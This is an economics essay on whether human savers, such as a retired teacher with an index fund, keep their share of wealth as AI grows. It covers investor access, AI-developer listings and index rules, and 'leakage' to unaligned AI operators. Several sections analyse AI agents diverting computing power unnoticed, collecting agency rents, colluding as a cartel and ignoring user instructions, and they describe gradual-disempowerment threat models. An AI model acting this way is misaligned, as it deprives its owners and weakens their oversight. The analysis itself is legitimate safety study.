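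There are two reasons to hope that AI founders would keep less than human founders do. First, Kogan and colleagues suggest that inventors can demand so much because ideas are scarcer than capital. Running a thousand copies of an AI inventor may make ideas plentiful, and competition could then hold down an AI inventor's reward as it would an AI operator's pay. Second, an AI can be owned, so a listed company that owns one can sell shares today in everything it will ever invent. Investors can't buy shares today in the inventions of human founders who haven't been born yet.

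Both reasons assume that the AI hands over its ideas. A human programmer who keeps her best idea to herself has to resign, raise money and hire people before she can profit from it. An unaligned AI that could own property, either directly or through a person acting for it, might build a business around its idea while still working for the company that owns it. The teacher would then own shares in the AI's company but not in the new business.

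## Which investors can reach the highest returns

A retired teacher can't get a founder's stake in a new company, and she usually can't join the investors who pay for its first data center either. By the time the company's shares reach her index fund, richer investors may have owned it for years and collected most of its growth. The market return would then be an average of a high return for early investors and a lower one for everyone else, and her fund would earn the lower one.

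### Do richer people earn higher returns?

The best evidence comes from Scandinavia, where governments have kept unusually complete records of what people own. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) measured the returns that Norwegian taxpayers earned between 2005 and 2015. The wealth-weighted average was 3.8 percent a year after inflation. But people at the 90th percentile of wealth earned about 18 percentage points a year more than people at the 10th, or 10 points more after tax.

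Much of that gap probably comes from debt rather than access to good investments. Norwegians at the 10th percentile owed about $32,000 more than they owned, and interest payments made the average return negative for people in that position.

Differences between people who own the same kind of asset matter more here. Private businesses returned an average of 10.4 percent a year, compared with 4.2 percent for risky financial assets such as listed shares, but the median return on a private business was only 0.5 percent. Returns differed persistently even between savers with insured bank deposits, who took no risk. Fagereng and colleagues could explain about a third of the variation in returns with observed factors such as wealth and exposure to risk, and half once they allowed for lasting differences between individuals. They attribute these differences partly to financial knowledge and a talent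 for running businesses.

Bach, Calvet and Sodini (2020), in *Rich Pickings*, reached a different conclusion using records of every Swedish household between 2000 and 2007. They estimated each household's expected return from the risks in everything it owned, rather than measuring the return it actually got. After subtracting debts, households in the second-poorest tenth could expect to earn 0.4 percentage points a year more than the return on a safe asset. The broad middle could expect 4.5 to 5 points more, and the richest 0.01 percent could expect 8.3. The rich had higher expected returns mainly because they took more market-wide risk. Bach and colleagues found no sign that the rich picked better shares, or that private companies paid their owners more than the risk justified.

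The two studies disagree partly because they value private companies differently. The Norwegian study compares a company's accounting profits with its value for tax. Its authors admit this may exaggerate how much returns rise with wealth. The Swedish study uses the prices investors pay for comparable companies. Fagereng and colleagues object that the Swedish method misses good and bad timing, because it assigns the same expected return to everyone who holds an asset, however long they hold it.

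Norwegian households had full access to the stock market but lost about half of its extra return by trading at the wrong times. The market earned 11.2 percentage points a year more than government bills over the period, while households' own shares earned only 5.4 points more, because households bought near the peak and sold near the bottom of the 2008 crash. A passive owner who held on would have earned much more.

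The richest Swedes also took large risks on particular companies, which made their returns vary by 27.5 percent a year, compared with about 6 percent for households in the ninth decile. When returns compound, this variation lowers typical growth by roughly half its square, or 3.8 percentage points a year for the richest and 0.2 for the ninth decile. This cancels nearly all of the richest households' advantage over the middle. The richest still pull ahead as a group because a few of them do extremely well. An investor who could buy a small stake in all their companies would earn the group's average with far less risk, but private companies don't offer small stakes to everyone.

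University endowments are more like the teacher's fund, since professionals manage them for somebody else. The economist Thomas Piketty compares the returns of 850 American universities from 1980 to 2010 in a passage from *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that Shaplin (2014) reproduces.

| Size of endowment | Average yearly return after inflation | What $1 becomes after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
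| Under $100 million | 6.2% | $6 |
| Over $1 billion | 8.8% | $13 |
| Harvard, Yale and Princeton | 10.2% | $18 |

Piketty argues that larger endowments can hire better managers and reach more kinds of investment. The second advantage seems to be more important. *Do Some University Endowments earn Alpha* (2012) traces the elite endowments' superior returns over 20 years mainly to how they divided their money between types of asset, and finds no sign that they gained from choosing managers or timing the market. *some snapshots of university endowments* (2019) reports that large endowments are much more likely to use private equity, venture capital and similar investments. A small college that tries to copy Yale's portfolio may not be able to persuade the best venture funds to take its money.

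The teacher can therefore get part of the rich investor's return by taking more risk, for example by moving her savings from a bank account into shares. But Trammell reports that 42 percent of Americans owned no shares in 2022, and that the poorer half of households held only 1 percent of the listed shares that households owned. About half of that poorer group's wealth is in housing, and a cheap house in Kansas City isn't used to build computers or robots. These people wouldn't earn the market return in an AI boom, even if index funds became very easy to buy.

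### Why fast-growing companies stay private

Some investments have a fixed cost that only a large investor can justify paying. Suppose it costs $100,000 to check a private company properly, and the company should earn five percentage points more than the market next year. An investor who puts in $10 million would earn $500,000 more than the market return, well above the cost of the check, but one who puts in $1 million would earn only $50,000 more and would do better with an index fund.

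A significant part of each year's growth comes from small new companies that expand very quickly, largely by taking customers from older ones. They are usually private at this stage, so the teacher's fund owns the older companies but not the new ones taking their customers.

Trammell calculates from Federal Reserve data that private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent today. The main explanation is the growing importance of intangible assets, such as unpublished technology. Outsiders can count a shipping line's ships more easily than they can tell whether a secret chip design will work. If the chip company published the design to reassure investors, its rivals could read it too. Small investors who can't check the design will pay less for the shares than a large private investor who can, so the company sells to the large investor.

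Inequality could widen the gap between rich and poor investors' returns. Companies go public, despite the cost, to reach a much larger pool of money. If a few people owned nearly everything, few companies would list to reach everyone else's savings. But AI could narrow the gap by making secret technology easier to value, or by making it cheaper to combine many small savings into a large investment. Trammell expects the outcome to depend on which of these trends moves faster, but thinks the gap is unlikely to vanish entirely.

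If the private 19 percent of capital earned five points a year more than the rest, an investor who owned only listed companies would fall behind the average by about 0.95 points a year and lose half of her share in 73 years. But the 19 percent includes old family businesses as well as AI startups, and the Swedish results give some reason to doubt that private companies as a whole earn so much more after adjusting for risk. The teacher worries more that a handful of exceptional companies might stay private until they had done most of their growing.

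### Buying part of an AI developer in late 2026

Trammell's example of an investment closed to ordinary savers was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Sultan of Oman could invest in it directly, but an American saving through a 401(k), the usual workplace retirement account, could not. This has already changed. SpaceX now owns xAI, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes, and went public in June 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed in November. Zacks' *What is Anthropic?* explains that before then, generally only institutions and accredited investors could buy its shares. Under American law, accredited investors are broadly people with a high income or at least $1 million, not counting their home.

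| AI developer | How an ordinary saver can own part of it in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Buy its shares directly, or hold a fund that tracks an index it has joined |
| xAI | Buy shares in SpaceX, or hold a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 |
| Google DeepMind | Buy shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, or hold almost any broad fund |
| OpenAI | Own it indirectly through Microsoft, which holds a stake; a listing may come in 2027 |

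A few funds open to anyone, such as the ARK Venture Fund, have also held shares in private AI developers. These indirect stakes give the teacher some of the growth, but not in the right proportion. If she owns 1 percent of Microsoft and Microsoft owns a quarter of a private company, she indirectly owns a quarter of 1 percent of that company, and she may not be able to buy shares in its other owners.

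Anthropic's listing was the largest ever, but the public bought only a small part of the company. Krudy (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that Anthropic sold 980 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, at $83 each, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that up to a fifth of those shares, or about 1 percent of the company, were set aside for individual investors. Private investors had valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025. Some of the increase since then came from new investment, but most was growth that ordinary savers could own only through companies such as Amazon and Google.

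Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50, giving investors who bought at the offer price an immediate paper gain of 34 percent, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. The shares fell back below $83 within a week. They then rose to $121.04 by December 3, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). With luck or good judgment, an ordinary saver who missed the offer could have bought for less a few days later, whereas an index fund's rules determine when it buys.

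Indexes differ widely in how soon they admit newly listed companies. Nasdaq now lets a very large company join the Nasdaq-100, an index of the 100 largest non-financial companies on its exchange, after 15 trading days. SpaceX joined under this rule in July, and Anthropic will join on December 21. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the index provider MSCI brought Anthropic's entry forward to November 30 and that FTSE Russell, another provider, is adding it in December. The S&P 500 requires new listings to wait 12 months. Veiga (2026), in *Operator of S&P 500 decides against fast-tracking 'MegaCap' IPOs*, reports that its operator considered halving the wait but kept it, along with a requirement that companies be profitable. A teacher with an S&P 500 fund will therefore own no Anthropic shares through it before November 2027.

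The wait costs her something only if Anthropic outperforms the rest of the market in the meantime. If it made up 2 percent of the market and doubled relative to everything else, her fund would fall about two percentage points behind. If it halved, she would come out one point ahead. This is a small bet for a single company, but it would be a large one if several AI developers grew to a third of the market before her fund held them.

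Early entry has its own cost, because index funds must buy even when the price is high. Parekh reports JPMorgan's estimate that funds tracking the Nasdaq-100 will need more than $12 billion of Anthropic shares, or about 100 million shares at the December 3 price. But employees and early investors can start selling up to 303 million shares on December 15, six days before Anthropic joins the index. If many of them want to sell, the funds may not have to pay much extra.

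Even a fund that holds every listed company may own too little of Anthropic, because many indexes count only the shares that are free to trade. If insiders hold 95 percent of a company and never sell, a fund that owns 1 percent of the tradable shares owns only 0.05 percent of the company. As insiders sell, the fund buys more, but at the current price, after much of the company's growth has already happened. So the teacher can now own part of most leading AI developers, but not yet as large a fraction as she owns of older companies.

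### The claim that AI advisers will equalize returns

AI might remove the advantages of rich investors by giving everybody equally good advice. Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarizes such an argument from the blog No Set Gauge. AI takes over all work, including founding companies, so nobody can get rich by having a good idea. Everyone has roughly equally good AI investment advisers, so everyone earns the same return. The economy might grow enormously, but the distribution of wealth would stay about where it was when AI took over.

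Alexander doubts that the distribution would freeze, and thinks it fairly likely that governments would tax the rich enough to even it out. The premise about advisers is also doubtful. Trammell expects equally good advice only for investors with equal budgets, and budgets will still differ. If $1 million of computing power improves an investor's return by one percentage point, someone with $1 billion gains $10 million from buying it, while someone with $10 million gains only $100,000, which is less than the computing power costs.

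In public markets this may not matter much to the teacher, since share prices already reflect much of what rich investors' AIs have learned. Private deals have no public price to guide her. She may also be unable to buy shares in a private company that her adviser correctly recommends. Equal advice leads to equal returns only when everyone can act on it, and Trammell expects some of the fastest-growing investments to stay open only to large private investors.

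Advice is even less useful to someone who already owns a fixed fraction of everything, because she has no investments left to choose. Alexander is wary of trying to pick AI winners. The computing revolution didn't make IBM's shareholders rich, the internet didn't do much for Yahoo's, and investors who try too hard to choose the right company could miss the boom altogether.

### Legal barriers and AI investors

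In his notes on gradual disempowerment, Tom Davidson suggested that people could keep up by having AIs invest for them. A commenter replied that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with an AI adviser. This seemed to be mostly an unintended result of consumer protection laws and of rules that discourage companies from going public, and had nothing to do with misaligned AI.

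Another reader asked why this would help AIs, since humans should find it easier than AIs to become accredited investors. The first commenter agreed that the law would probably shut out most AIs too, but suggested that those inside the most successful companies could copy themselves and expand very quickly. The other side saw no reason why these AIs would outgrow humans who had AI help and the same access. On this view, the barriers concentrate wealth among the humans allowed in, at the expense of other humans and AIs.

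Both sides can be right, depending on which investors can reach the highest returns. Suppose people without access to those returns own $89.10 of every $100, people with access own $9.90, and unaligned AIs own $1. In this example, everyone reinvests all their returns, and access adds five percentage points a year to the growth of an investor's wealth.

| Who has access to the best investments | Share of all humans after 100 years | Share of humans without access after 100 years | Share of all humans in the long run |
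|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 99% | 89% | 99% |
| Rich humans only | 99.9% | 6% | 100% |
| Rich humans and AIs | 91% | 5% | 91% |
| AIs only | 40% | 36% | 0% |

In the second row, laws that keep AIs out protect the human share but ruin the teacher's. This row fits today's world, where rich people can own shares in their own names and AIs can't. The third row describes the reply that the wealth of humans and AIs with equal access should grow equally fast. The human share falls at first, because a larger fraction of AI wealth starts with access, but it settles at about 91 percent once the people with access own nearly all human wealth.

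The last row describes the dangerous case, which could arise without a law that favors AIs. A private company can choose its investors, and one run by AIs might prefer AI investors that bring computing power or make decisions in seconds. Securities law also restricts who may buy shares but not who may found a company, so AIs that got their stakes as founders would avoid the barrier. The reply also depends on humans getting help as good as their rivals' own abilities. If there is an alignment tax on judging private deals, rich humans could have the same legal access as AIs and still earn less.

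### Pooled funds and easier listing

Small investors can share the fixed cost of evaluating a private company by pooling their money. If a thousand teachers each put $10,000 into a fund, the fund can spend $100,000 checking a company, at a cost of $100 each. In the earlier example, each teacher would gain $500. For the same purpose, Trammell suggests letting at least some banks invest savings deposits more freely, though he acknowledges that this might amount to a subsidy through deposit insurance. In August 2025, President Trump ordered the US Labor Department to reconsider its guidance on private assets in 401(k) plans, which could open these investments to many more savers.

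Pooling gives savers access to the high return, but high fees can cancel the benefit. Private funds have traditionally charged about 2 percent a year plus a fifth of the profits. If private companies earn 25 percent and the market earns 20, a fund on those terms takes 6.6 points and leaves its investors with 18.4 percent, less than they would have earned in an index fund.

Governments could also encourage companies to go public earlier. Trammell proposes lighter rules for public companies, heavier ones for private companies, or different tax rates for the two. The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further and proposes that countries at the frontier merge their AI efforts into a few publicly traded companies, or even one, and regulate them like utilities. This would come close to letting the teacher buy 1 percent of all frontier AI, but it would reduce or eliminate the competition between operators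 that is supposed to make them hand over the return.

So far, governments and exchanges have made more modest changes. Nasdaq's March 2026 faster entry rule gets large companies into index funds sooner but doesn't make them list earlier. Individuals' access to shares at the offer price still depends on how many the company sets aside for them.

### Public wealth funds

None of these measures helps someone with nothing to invest, but governments can own capital on behalf of their citizens. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which invests surplus oil revenue, was worth about $1 trillion in mid-2019. That was $190,000 for every Norwegian, roughly what the median Norwegian taxpayer owned privately.

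Norway's oil fund doesn't pay citizens directly. The government may use up to about 3 percent of it each year for spending or tax cuts, so who benefits depends on the budget. Fagereng and colleagues point out that tax cuts would mostly go to the rich because they pay the most tax, while programs for the poor would have the opposite effect. Alaska's Permanent Fund, also built on oil, does pay residents directly.

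Under a 2025 law, the US government deposits $1,000 in an investment account for every American child born from 2025 to 2028. The money must go into funds that track American shares, so the children will earn roughly the return on listed companies from birth. They will miss any growth that happens before a company lists, and $1,000 buys only a very small share of the market.

OpenAI once capped its investors' profits at up to 100 times their investment. Anything beyond that was to go to its nonprofit, which would have given the public a claim on a private company without anyone having to buy shares. Alexander considered this about as socially responsible as an AI company could be, though the nonprofit's plans for the money were never clear. OpenAI has since dropped the cap, and its nonprofit holds shares instead.

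A large public fund could buy into private companies on the same terms as other big investors, which would help citizens who can't invest in them on their own. But the fund would also need to save some of its returns. Norway's 3 percent spending limit is meant to match its fund's long-run return after inflation, so a government that spends the full amount keeps the fund's value steady. If an AI earned the same return and reinvested all of it, the fund's value would fall by half relative to the AI's holdings in about 23 years, unless citizens saved the money that the government passed on to them.

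## When operators keep part of the return

The argument for passive ownership assumes that operators hand over everything they earn except their running costs. An unaligned AI might instead keep some of the return, so it could grow rich even if it owned nothing when the retired teacher's fund hired it. It might be paid more than its running costs, divert resources to its own projects without anyone noticing, or collect an agency rent, which is what an agent earns beyond the cost of its work because its principal can't fully observe or check it. The amount it reinvests for itself each year, as a fraction of human-owned capital, is called leakage, or f.

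### Lost money and leaked money

Suppose humans own $99, unaligned AIs own $1, and capital earns 20 percent a year. If humans run their capital with aligned AI and pay an alignment tax of two percentage points, they earn $1.98 less in the first year, and nobody else gets that money. Humans end the year with $116.82 and the AIs with $1.20, so the human share is 98.98 percent.

Suppose humans hire unaligned operators that keep two percentage points of the return. Humans again end the year with $116.82, but the AIs have $3.18 because they received the missing $1.98. The human share is therefore 97.35 percent. Humans are equally rich in both cases, but their share falls about a hundred times as far in the second.

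The general rule is simple arithmetic rather than a published result. A group's share changes each year by the share itself times the difference between the group's growth rate and the growth rate of all wealth. Let capital grow at a rate g. Under an alignment tax τ, human wealth grows at g − τ and all wealth grows at g − τs. Under leakage, human wealth grows at g − f, but all wealth still grows at g, because the leaked money stays in the economy. The yearly change in the human share is therefore

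- operating with aligned AI: −τs(1 − s)
- passive ownership with leakage: −fs

Passive ownership is better at the margin only if

f < τ(1 − s)

With a tax of two points and a human share of 99 percent, leakage must be below 0.02 points a year. At a 20 percent return, operators must keep less than a thousandth of what they earn. If humans own half of all wealth, the limit rises to one point. The tax does little harm to a group that owns nearly everything because it shrinks the whole economy almost as much as it shrinks the group's wealth, whereas leakage enriches rivals who started with almost nothing.

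"At the margin" means the rule compares the two approaches at today's share. The ranking can change over longer periods, as the table shows for humans who start with 99 percent. The table uses continuous compounding, which makes the tax slightly more harmful than annual compounding would.

| Human share after | Aligned AI, tax of 2 points | Passive, leakage of 0.02 points | Passive, leakage of 0.2 points | Passive, leakage of 1 point |
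|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 97.3% | 98.0% | 89.6% | 60.0% |
| 100 years | 93.1% | 97.0% | 81.1% | 36.4% |
| 200 years | 64.5% | 95.1% | 66.4% | 13.4% |
| 400 years | 3.2% | 91.4% | 44.5% | 1.8% |

With leakage of 0.2 points, passive ownership is worse for humans than running their own capital for nearly two centuries, and better after that. Humans would do best to run their own capital until their share fell to 90 percent, which would take about 120 years, and then become passive owners. After 400 years, their share would be 51 percent.

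An individual owner like the teacher compares only what she would earn, because her own choice has no visible effect on the human share. If leakage is one point, passive ownership pays her 19 percent and aligned AI pays her 18, so she will sensibly choose passive ownership. If everyone does the same, the human share falls to half in about 68 years instead of 230. Whenever leakage is between τ(1 − s) and τ, each owner earns more from passive ownership, but humans as a group end up with a smaller share.

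The rule assumes that both groups spend the same fraction of their wealth, all claims hold up in court, founders don't dilute anyone, and aligned operators keep nothing for themselves. Money that human managers keep doesn't count as leakage, since it stays with humans.

The most important assumption is that AIs reinvest everything they keep. If they spend it all on things that earn nothing later, what they keep has the same effect on the human share as an alignment tax of the same size. If they save a tenth of it and the human share is 99 percent, operators can keep up to about 0.18 points before passive ownership becomes the worse choice. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether an unaligned AI wants to accumulate capital or just to use some computing power today.

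### Wages above running costs

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson gives three reasons to doubt that AIs would earn their way to owning the economy:

1. If AIs earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to its owners, who are human.
2. If AIs do earn wages, people can quickly build more computing power and run more copies, which pushes wages down toward the cost of running them.
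3. If wages stay well above that cost anyway, governments can tax them at more than 50 percent and give the money to people.

Davidson also sees no competitive pressure for AIs to own capital. A person who tells her AI to make her as much money as possible, and never checks in, can compete just as well as someone whose AI keeps its earnings. This is a good reason to think owners won't have to offer wages. But an AI that nobody checks is also best placed to take money without permission, and Davidson expects AI to invest well for humans only when leaving aside sabotage by misaligned AI. An unpaid AI could still keep computing power for its own purposes.

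The second step has to work almost perfectly while humans own nearly everything. Suppose it costs $2 a year to run the AI that manages $100 of capital. If the AI charges 1 percent more than its costs, it keeps two cents, or 0.02 percentage points of the return, which is already the most that humans who own 99 percent of capital can afford to give up. Wages may well end up close to the cost of computing power, as Davidson expects, and still not be close enough.

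Taxes have the same problem. If operators earned a surplus of two points a year on human capital, a 50 percent tax would still leave them one point to save. Cutting leakage to 0.02 points would take a 99 percent tax. Governments would also have to tax the surplus rather than the whole wage. AIs that only just cover their running costs have no surplus to tax, so if people can freely add more copies at that cost, a tax on the whole wage makes operators more expensive to hire, and the owners pay it.

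A high tax on the surplus would be harder to avoid if all governments imposed it, because AI workers can probably move as easily as the computers they run on. Trammell expects full automation to make capital more mobile, since robot factories won't need to be near skilled workers.

### Does all income go to the owners of capital?

The first of Davidson's steps resembles the central claim of *Capital in the 22nd Century*, which Trammell wrote with Dwarkesh Patel. In rich countries, owners of capital have historically received between 20 and 40 percent of income, and workers have received most of the rest. Trammell and Patel expect capital's share to rise toward 100 percent under full automation, when capital is abundant and machines can produce every good and service or a close substitute for it. A shortage of workers would no longer limit the use of capital. People might still work, even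 for very high wages, but their wages would be a tiny part of total income.

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share may rise a long way but doubts that it will reach 100 percent. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, he argues that this would happen only if machines became perfect substitutes for people, leaving nothing at which people have even a comparative advantage, or if capital grew without limit relative to labor.

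Capital grows without limit only if another machine is always worth building. Savers want perhaps 3 percent a year for waiting, and they also have to recover what the machine loses in value. Rapid progress increases that loss, because next year's chip makes this year's obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year, a new machine must earn more than 33 percent a year, no matter how many machines already exist. If the return falls below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital receiving 70 or 80 percent of income.

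*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) models how labor might keep a share of income. The economy combines mental and physical work, and physical work always receives a fraction β of income. If one essential physical task can never be automated, workers receive β forever, even with unlimited computing power. This result depends on such a task existing, and robots keep getting better at physical work.

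Albrecht's reply matters for leakage because people can offset leakage by saving some of their wages. Suppose capital receives 80 percent of income and human workers receive 20 percent. If capital earns 20 percent a year, total wages equal 5 percent of the world's wealth. If workers save a fifth of their wages, they add savings equal to 1 percent of the world's wealth each year. With leakage of one percentage point a year, the human share of wealth would then settle at 50 percent, whereas without wages it would fall toward zero.

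So if Trammell and Patel are right, passive owners receive more income at first but have less protection against leakage. Even with a capital share of 100 percent, people might not own the capital. Trammell and Patel's essay assumes that people own AI workers, and even AI entrepreneurs, and pass them on to their children. Mowshowitz expects AIs to own capital themselves if the law allows it. The human share of income could then fall to roughly zero while capital still received all the income.

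### What Hanson and Christiano disagree about

Paul Christiano described a future in which AI becomes very good at goals that are easy to measure, and people gradually lose control of the economy. Companies would learn to report profits without creating value, and advisers would manipulate investors into believing their money had done some good. AI systems that sought influence would tend to gain it and spread.

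Robin Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that this looks like an ordinary agency problem with an extreme outcome. Economists have studied agency problems at length, and he knows of nothing in their work to suggest that people become catastrophically worse off as their agents become more capable. He finds it easier to believe that if agents do twice as much for us, we lose about twice as much to agency failures and they collect about twice as much in rents.

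Hanson adds that most models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents in them are still modest. He gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs ministers to run a kingdom. The child would not obviously do worse with cleverer ministers, and Hanson suspects the child would do better.

A survey of this economic literature, which Davidson helped to write and which contains Christiano's reply, found it less reassuring. The survey found only two papers with models in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that courts enforce every contract and that the principal knows everything the agent could do. A principal without that knowledge, like a monarch who doesn't know that poison exists, is in much more danger. The economist Daniel Garrett told the survey team that one could easily write a model in which the agent earns its reward through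 a harmful action the principal never thought of, and that nobody should read the existing literature as ruling this out.

A commenter countered that real employers are often unaware of what their agents can do, so economists would have good reason to model this if it caused a large part of ordinary agency problems. That is fair, but a human employer and employee are much closer in ability than a person and a very advanced AI. Hanson's argument from the literature therefore gets weaker as AI becomes more capable than its owners, and it is weakest for the AI that Christiano worries about most.

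Christiano's reply doesn't depend on settling this, because he argues that his scenario requires only ordinary rents, since AIs start with almost nothing and receive rents year after year. He and Hanson agree that agency rents are what could make AIs rich, and that without them most of the wealth AI creates could go to the owners of capital.

Suppose, following Hanson's assumption that rents stay in proportion, that operators always keep 5 percent of what capital earns. At a return of 20 percent, they keep one percentage point a year, and the human share halves every 69 years. Over the same 69 years, human wealth grows by a factor of about half a million. Hanson is therefore right that people can gain enormously by hiring such agents, and Christiano is right that they can lose most of their share by doing so.

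The human share shrinks faster when returns are higher. At a return of 5 percent, the same operators would keep a quarter of a percentage point a year, and the human share would take 277 years to halve. Rents become a problem if operators save them, even if the rents grow no faster than the economy.

### Why bidding doesn't always remove rents

If AIs are cheap to copy, competition among them might eliminate their rents. After Wei Dai raised this objection, the survey's claim was softened from "agents will get some rents" to "agents could get some rents". But a standard economic model shows how a rent can survive even when many identical agents want the job.

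Suppose the teacher's fund hires an AI to run a project. Careful work takes $1 worth of computing power, which the AI would rather use for itself. The project succeeds 90 percent of the time if the AI works carefully and 60 percent of the time if it doesn't. The fund sees only whether the project succeeds, so it pays a bonus for success. Careful work raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $3.33 to make careful work worthwhile for the AI. On average the AI then receives $3 for work that costs it $1, and the remaining $2 is its rent.

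A second AI offers to do the job for a bonus of only $2. The fund should refuse, because the AI would make 80 cents on average from careful work and $1.20 from careless work, so it would take the job and do it badly. Bidding therefore can't push the bonus below the level at which careful work earns an operator at least as much as careless work.

Better monitoring reduces the rent. If careless work succeeded only 10 percent of the time, a bonus of $1.25 would be enough and the rent would fall to 12.5 cents. For a one-year project using $100 of capital, that is a drop from 2 percentage points to 0.125. The rent would fall below 0.02 points only if careless work failed more than 98 percent of the time.

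The fund could also charge the AI $2 for the job in advance, which would cancel the rent. An AI with no savings can't pay, but the company that built it could pay or promise to cover any losses. The fund could instead hire an AI that gains less from careless work and therefore needs a smaller bonus. Competition would then favor operators with less reason to cheat, as long as the fund could tell which ones they were.

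### When operators stop competing

Bidding helps even less if the operators avoid undercutting one another, which they may do without discussing it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. German petrol stations that adopted algorithmic pricing in 2017 provide evidence of this outside the laboratory. One explanation is that the algorithms stop experimenting too early to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. Forcing them to experiment more moves prices back toward the competitive level.

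More advanced AIs could cooperate deliberately. If two programs can read each other's source code, each can commit to cooperating only with programs that will cooperate in return. This can sustain cooperation even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player would otherwise do better by betraying the other. An operator tempted to offer the teacher a better deal would know that its competitors could predict the offer.

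Because owners could still earn 18 percent with aligned operators, a cartel that earns 20 percent can keep at most two percentage points. But that is a hundred times the leakage that humans with a 99 percent share can afford. If the cartel kept the full two points, their share would fall to half in 34 years, far sooner than if they had hired the aligned operators. Each owner would have no reason to switch, since she would earn 18 percent either way.

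In Pinter's economic model of AI diversion, putting one AI in charge of many companies can either increase or reduce diversion. A controller large enough to influence wages takes into account that when its agents do less useful work, companies hire fewer people and wages fall, which makes diversion cheaper. If wages take 40 percent of output and one controller runs every company, this wage effect alone reduces the gain from useful work by 40 percent. But a large controller also suffers more of the damage from any common disaster that diversion causes, which gives it a reason to divert less.

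### Do owners need perfect price discrimination?

Beren Millidge argues that even a complete human monopoly on capital wouldn't stop leakage. A monopolist that charges everyone the same price leaves something for the customers who would have paid more. To capture everything, humans would have to charge each AI the most it was willing to pay, which economists call perfect price discrimination. That would require knowing what every AI could earn with the capital, which is especially hard when new technology is changing the economy.

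This is partly right. Suppose humans have five blocks of capital worth $100 each, and five different AIs can earn $20, $22, $24, $26 and $28 a year on a block. To rent out all five at a single price, humans can charge no more than $20 each. The blocks earn $120 in total, so the AIs keep $20 a year, or 4% of the $500 of capital.

If anyone can copy the best AI, copies of it run all five blocks and earn $28 on each. The copies bid against each other until owners receive the full $28 and the AIs keep nothing, even though no owner knew in advance what any of them could earn. Owners could also capture all the value through perfect price discrimination, but competition among identical operators achieves this with a single price.

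Millidge's argument therefore applies to whatever other operators can't copy, such as a secret method or unique knowledge of a market. Such advantages were probably common among the early industrialists Millidge has in mind. They may be less common among AIs, because a complete copy of a worker includes everything the worker knows.

Easy copying can stop an operator's knowledge from being special, but this only helps owners if the copies compete. Two human managers who want to get rich have a reason to underbid each other, but two copies of an AI that want the same distant future may not care which of them controls the money, so neither gains by accepting less. A thousand copies of one unaligned model could act as a cartel and bid as one, so owners would need several models with different goals to get a real auction.

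Millidge also stresses that nobody can predict where the gains from new technology will appear, so some will go to AIs by accident. This is a bigger problem for a landlord than for a shareholder. A landlord who sets the rent in advance gets nothing extra if the tenant finds oil on the land. A shareholder is entitled to whatever profit is left, so she gains from the discovery without having predicted it. But to claim that profit she has to know about the oil, and the operator may be the only one who does.

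### Diversion that nobody notices

An operator can keep part of the return by hiding it, even without a high wage or a generous bonus. The best estimates so far of how much AI agents might divert are rough. Pinter asked four AI models to judge how strongly agents would favor an unauthorized task over their owners' profits. He then put twelve sets of answers through an economic model, which calculated that the agents would divert between 1 and 6.6 percent of computing capacity. These results are based on the AI models' opinions rather than measurements, and those AI models have an obvious conflict of interest.

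Diverted capacity isn't always leakage. In Pinter's model, an agent diverts capacity to earn a better score, for example by passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The score can't be spent, so the capacity is wasted. But *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) finds that personal AI agents recommend more expensive options to users who seem wealthy, even when the users tell them not to. The user pays too much, but the money goes to the seller, and the teacher's fund may well own part of the seller.

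Even a little saving by AI agents would change this. Suppose they divert 2 percent of what capital earns, or 0.4 points a year at a 20 percent return. When humans hold 99 percent of wealth and the alignment tax is two points, passive ownership would be better only if the agents turned less than about 4 percent of the diverted value into capital of their own.

Low diversion today may also not last. Under one set of assumptions, Pinter finds that agents could divert about 3, 35 or 87 percent of their capacity, though the middle outcome is unstable. If agents expect others to divert a lot, they expect a common disaster to wipe out much of the profit from honest work, so they divert more too. Two economies with the same machines and owners could therefore end up with very different levels of diversion.

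Economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes (2024) reach a more alarming conclusion in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* by letting diversion spread. They model an economy in which humans own every company, and machines make both consumer goods and new machines. Each machine's software determines how much of its output goes to new machines, which inherit that software. Occasionally, an error produces software that puts slightly too much output into new machines and too little into goods for people.

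If buyers can see exactly what the software does, companies pay less for machines that make too many copies of themselves, so they use fewer of them. The faulty software eventually disappears, even though every company cares only about its own profits.

But if buyers have only imperfect evidence of how a machine behaves, efficient production is unstable, however good the evidence is. The only stable outcome is for machines to make nothing but machines and for human consumption to fall to zero. This is because small errors are disproportionately hard to detect. As an error gets smaller, its reproductive advantage shrinks, but the price penalty shrinks much faster. Suppose that making the error ten times smaller cuts the advantage tenfold and the penalty a hundredfold. A small enough error can then spread, and once it has, a slightly larger one can spread too.

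In this economy, humans own all the capital throughout, and no AI holds money or shares. A calculation based on legal ownership would show no leakage, even if people were receiving less and less of what their machines produced. Any test for leakage therefore has to compare what owners receive with what their capital could have paid them.

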